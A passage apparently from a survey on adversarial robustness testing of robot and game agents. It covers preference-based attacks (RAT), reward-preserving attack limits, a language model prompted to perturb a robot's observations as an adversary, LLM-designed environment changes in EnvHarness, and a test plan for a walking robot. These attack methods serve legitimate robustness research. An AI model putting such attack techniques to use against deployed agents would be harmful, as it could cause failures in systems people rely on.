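|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0–0% | 0–5.5% |
| PA-AD | 0–3.5% | 0.5–79% |
| SA-RL | 0–39.5% | 0–63% |
| SA-RL with the true reward | 11.1–100% | 1.1–81% |
| RAT | 72.5–97.5% | 77.5–99% |

PA-AD and SA-RL used the same number of labels as RAT, except in the fourth row, where SA-RL received the exact reward for the harmful task. With that reward, SA-RL beat RAT on two of the eight wrong-place tests. RAT's results also varied, with an average of 72.5% and a standard deviation of 40 points in the wrong-place test on closing a window.

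The intention policy was the most important part of the attack. When Bai and colleagues removed it, the attack's success rate in the wrong-place test on opening a drawer fell from 99.1% to 21.7%. Removing the network that weights the states lowered the rate only to 91.3%, and in one other test the attack did slightly better without that network.

A program, rather than people, supplied the labels behind these success rates. It compared the clips using the exact reward for the harmful task, so its labels were always correct. The experiments therefore show that the search works with thousands of consistent judgements, but not how well it works with people, who make mistakes and disagree. The wrong-place tests used 9,000 labels each, which would take a person 12.5 hours at five seconds per label. With 3,000 labels, success in the drawer test was about 66%, compared with 97% for the full number.

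These tasks also didn't need human judgement, since a formula for the harmful behaviour already existed. Bai and colleagues come closer to the intended use with two simulated walking robots. Their attack made one run backwards and the other balance on one leg, but they report no success rates for these demonstrations.

Training an agent against RAT had mixed effects. On a door-locking task, the agent's average reward under three kinds of attack was 668, compared with 545 for the better of two older training methods. On a tap-opening task, it was 465, compared with 522 for the better older method.

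### Limiting the attack so that the task stays solvable

People can also let an algorithm choose the perturbation but decide how much of the task must remain possible. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the need for this limit with a robot crossing a narrow bridge. The robot can still recover on open ground when an attacker hides nearly everything from it, but the same attack on the bridge makes a fall almost certain, however long the robot trains.

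An agent can't learn from an impossible task, because reinforcement learning trains it to prefer actions that bring a higher return than the alternatives. If every action on the bridge ends in the same fall, none brings a higher return than the others.

The agent may also learn to avoid the bridge. That is sensible if there is a safe detour, but if the bridge is the only route, the agent gives up the task. The paper shows this failure in a small grid world with a goal in one corner and squares that end the episode with a penalty. A standard method that plans for the worst case kept away from the goal, while the version with limited attacks reached it.

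The limit has one main parameter, α, between 0 and 1. In each situation, an attack is allowed only if

Q_attack ≥ Q_worst + α(Q_normal − Q_worst)

Each Q is the highest expected return that an agent adapted to the conditions can still get from that point. Q_normal is the value without an attack, Q_worst is the value under the strongest attack the budget allows, and Q_attack is the value under the attack being tested. If Q_normal is 100, Q_worst is 20 and α is 0.6, Q_attack must be at least 68. The attacker can therefore use large perturbations on open ground but only small ones on the bridge.

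The value of α also determines how cautious the trained agent becomes. The agent should switch to a safer route roughly when the gain in the worst case is more than α/(1 − α) times the loss in normal conditions. With α at 0.6, a detour that loses 10 points in normal conditions is worth taking if it improves the worst case by more than 15. A person has to choose α because the right value depends on how much a failure matters.

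Nobody knows the best possible returns for a complicated robot, so the practical version estimates them from a slightly older copy of the agent. A network predicts the return that this copy would get under attacks of different sizes. The program tries 40 sizes, each three quarters of the one before, and finds the largest that satisfies the rule. It then draws the actual attack size at random, mostly from below that limit, so that the network is also trained on a range of other cases.

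In tests on the simulated HalfCheetah robot, values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength did well mainly at that strength. Training with random strengths gave broader protection, but the agent trained with α at 0.6 had higher returns at every strength tested and when undisturbed. The main results come from three training runs per setting. They cover only attacks on observations, so they don't show whether the method would help against pushes.

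The method also needs a change before a tester can use it to check whether an attack on a frozen agent is valid. If the agent under test serves as its own reference, the rule blocks attacks that lower its return too far, and those attacks may cause the failures the tester is looking for. A separate policy trained under the attack would be a better reference. It could also expose attacks that no agent could withstand, such as a diffusion-based attack that erases a pedestrian from the only camera image.

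### Language models as test designers

A language model can do some of the designer's work because it can propose changes from a description of the task. Gu and colleagues include a simple version of this in their benchmark, Robust Gymnasium. The documentation page *Observation Disruptor* gives the prompt, which instructs the model to act as an adversary. The model receives the robot's current state as a list of numbers, along with the current and previous rewards. If the reward has risen, the model is instructed to "slightly revise" the numbers, and the agent then receives the revised list.

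Gu and colleagues used a language model to attack a PPO agent controlling the four-legged Ant robot. The attacks reduced the agent's performance more than uniform random noise did, and attacking every 100 steps did more damage than attacking every 500. They did not compare the language model with a gradient attack or a learned adversary.

The comparison with random noise may also have been unequal. The documentation's example code includes the permitted noise range only as a request in the prompt and passes on the model's output without checking it. If the model sometimes exceeded the range, larger changes could explain some of the extra damage.

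*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a larger role. Its agents are also language models, which use text commands for tasks such as finding objects in a simulated house or repairing software. A second copy of the same model studies the agent's behaviour and writes code that changes the environment from outside. The original success-checking program stays in use.

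In one task, the agent has to put a clean mug on a desk. The paper illustrates four kinds of change:

- to the starting state, by hiding the mug in a closed drawer;
- to the actions, by removing a command that takes the agent straight to a chosen place;
- to the transitions, by making the cleaning command fail unless the agent is holding the mug;
- to the observations, by cutting the description of the room to two sentences.

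The designer model first examines five runs of the unmodified task and diagnoses a weakness. It then writes a change, and the agent attempts the modified task five times. Depending on the results, the designer accepts, rejects or revises the change, for up to five rounds. It is told that a success rate of zero caused by an impossible task is as useless as a perfect score. Changes to the starting state use only the agent's ordinary commands, so the new starting state is always reachable in the environment.

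Huang and colleagues mainly measured whether agents learned more from the modified tasks. They extracted written advice from the agents' attempts and gave it to the agents for new tasks. In the simulated house, the average success rate was 62.4% with advice from the original tasks and 68.3% with advice from the modified tasks. On a set of software repairs, the figures were 49.9% and 52.6%. These gains show that the modified tasks were useful for training, but they do not measure how many failures were found.

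In another experiment, more relevant to testing, Huang and colleagues asked the designer to adjust 100 household tasks so that the agent would succeed in 40% to 60% of attempts. The agent nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed at the original tasks, so only 6% of them were in this range. After the changes, 80% were. The designer could therefore make many tasks difficult without making them impossible.

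The designer was less successful with agents that had already learned from earlier rounds. By the third round of software tasks, the agent solved about a third of the training tasks on every attempt. The designer's attempts to make these tasks harder either had no effect or reduced the success rate to zero, so none of them produced a usable test.

A person can also describe the weakness and leave the coding to the designer. In one case, Huang and colleagues wrote that the agent tried to take objects from closed containers without opening them. The designer then started the task with the object in a closed drawer. This resembles the unit tests that Knott and colleagues wrote for Overcooked, except that the person supplied only a sentence describing the weakness.

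The changes in EnvHarness look more like human task variations than the revised numbers in Robust Gymnasium do, since a person could easily think of hiding a mug. But neither paper measures the resemblance. Researchers could measure it by giving people and a language model the same recordings of an agent, asking each to design 50 tests within the same limits, and comparing which failures the tests exposed. Comparing only how the tests look would not be enough, because a small difference in a drawer's position might determine whether the agent fails.

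*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared human and automated testers of language-model systems. It found that automation did better on tasks that needed systematic exploration, while people sometimes did better on those that needed a new idea. These systems and tasks differ from the robots and games above, so the result is only a rough guide to them.

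### A test plan for the walking robot

The plan below is a proposal for combining these methods in a test of the four-legged walking robot. The earlier experiments support some of its parts, but they did not test the whole sequence, and the numbers of testers and training runs are only starting points.

The engineers who maintain the robot use measurements to set limits on each kind of disturbance, including how fast it may change. They could start with the limits that Shi and colleagues used, but the team should test orientation errors of 2, 3 and 4 degrees, because a one-degree difference decided whether the earlier attack worked. Software must enforce every limit, including in tests that a language model proposes.

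Formulas can define failures such as falls, collisions between the trunk and legs, and excessive torque. Operators might also worry about behaviour that is harder to define, such as a lurch that could hit someone walking beside the robot. For such behaviour, they can compare pairs of clips, as in RAT. Two people should label some of the same pairs, because frequent disagreement would mean that the attacker has no clear target.

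The team freezes the policy and gives five people two hours each to make the simulated robot fall. They can use a joystick or describe situations for a programmer to set up, and a language model can suggest more starting positions and terrain. Learned adversaries also attack the policy through commands, orientation errors and forces on the feet, separately and in every combination. Testing three limits for orientation errors brings the total to 15 settings. Five training runs for each setting, in case some go wrong, would produce 75 adversaries. Random pushes within the same limits provide a baseline.

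For each type of failure, the team trains a copy of the policy on the disturbance that caused the failure, to check that the task was possible. If the copy still fails, the case stays undecided. An engineer and an operator then watch the recordings and judge whether the disturbances could occur together in use. They rerun each failure with one disturbance removed at a time to find out which ones are needed to cause it. They should record a reason for every case they dismiss, because a strange-looking failure can still reveal a real weakness. The team then reproduces some of the failures on the real robot, with a harness to catch it, to rule out errors in the simulator.

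**Repairing and testing again.** The team continues training the policy on a mixture of ordinary and attacked episodes, as Shi and colleagues did. A reward-preserving limit could keep the attacks from making the task impossible. The repaired policy then faces four tests:

- The team replays the old failures to check that the repair fixed them.
- It trains 75 new adversaries against the repaired policy.
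- Five people who did not take part in the first round, and have not seen its results, try to make the robot fall.
- The robot completes 3,000 trials with ordinary random disturbances, enough to be likely to reveal a failure rate of 0.1%, and the team compares its speed errors and falls with those of the original policy.

The team sends any new failure back to the reviewers. After another repair, it repeats all four tests with newly trained adversaries and new people.
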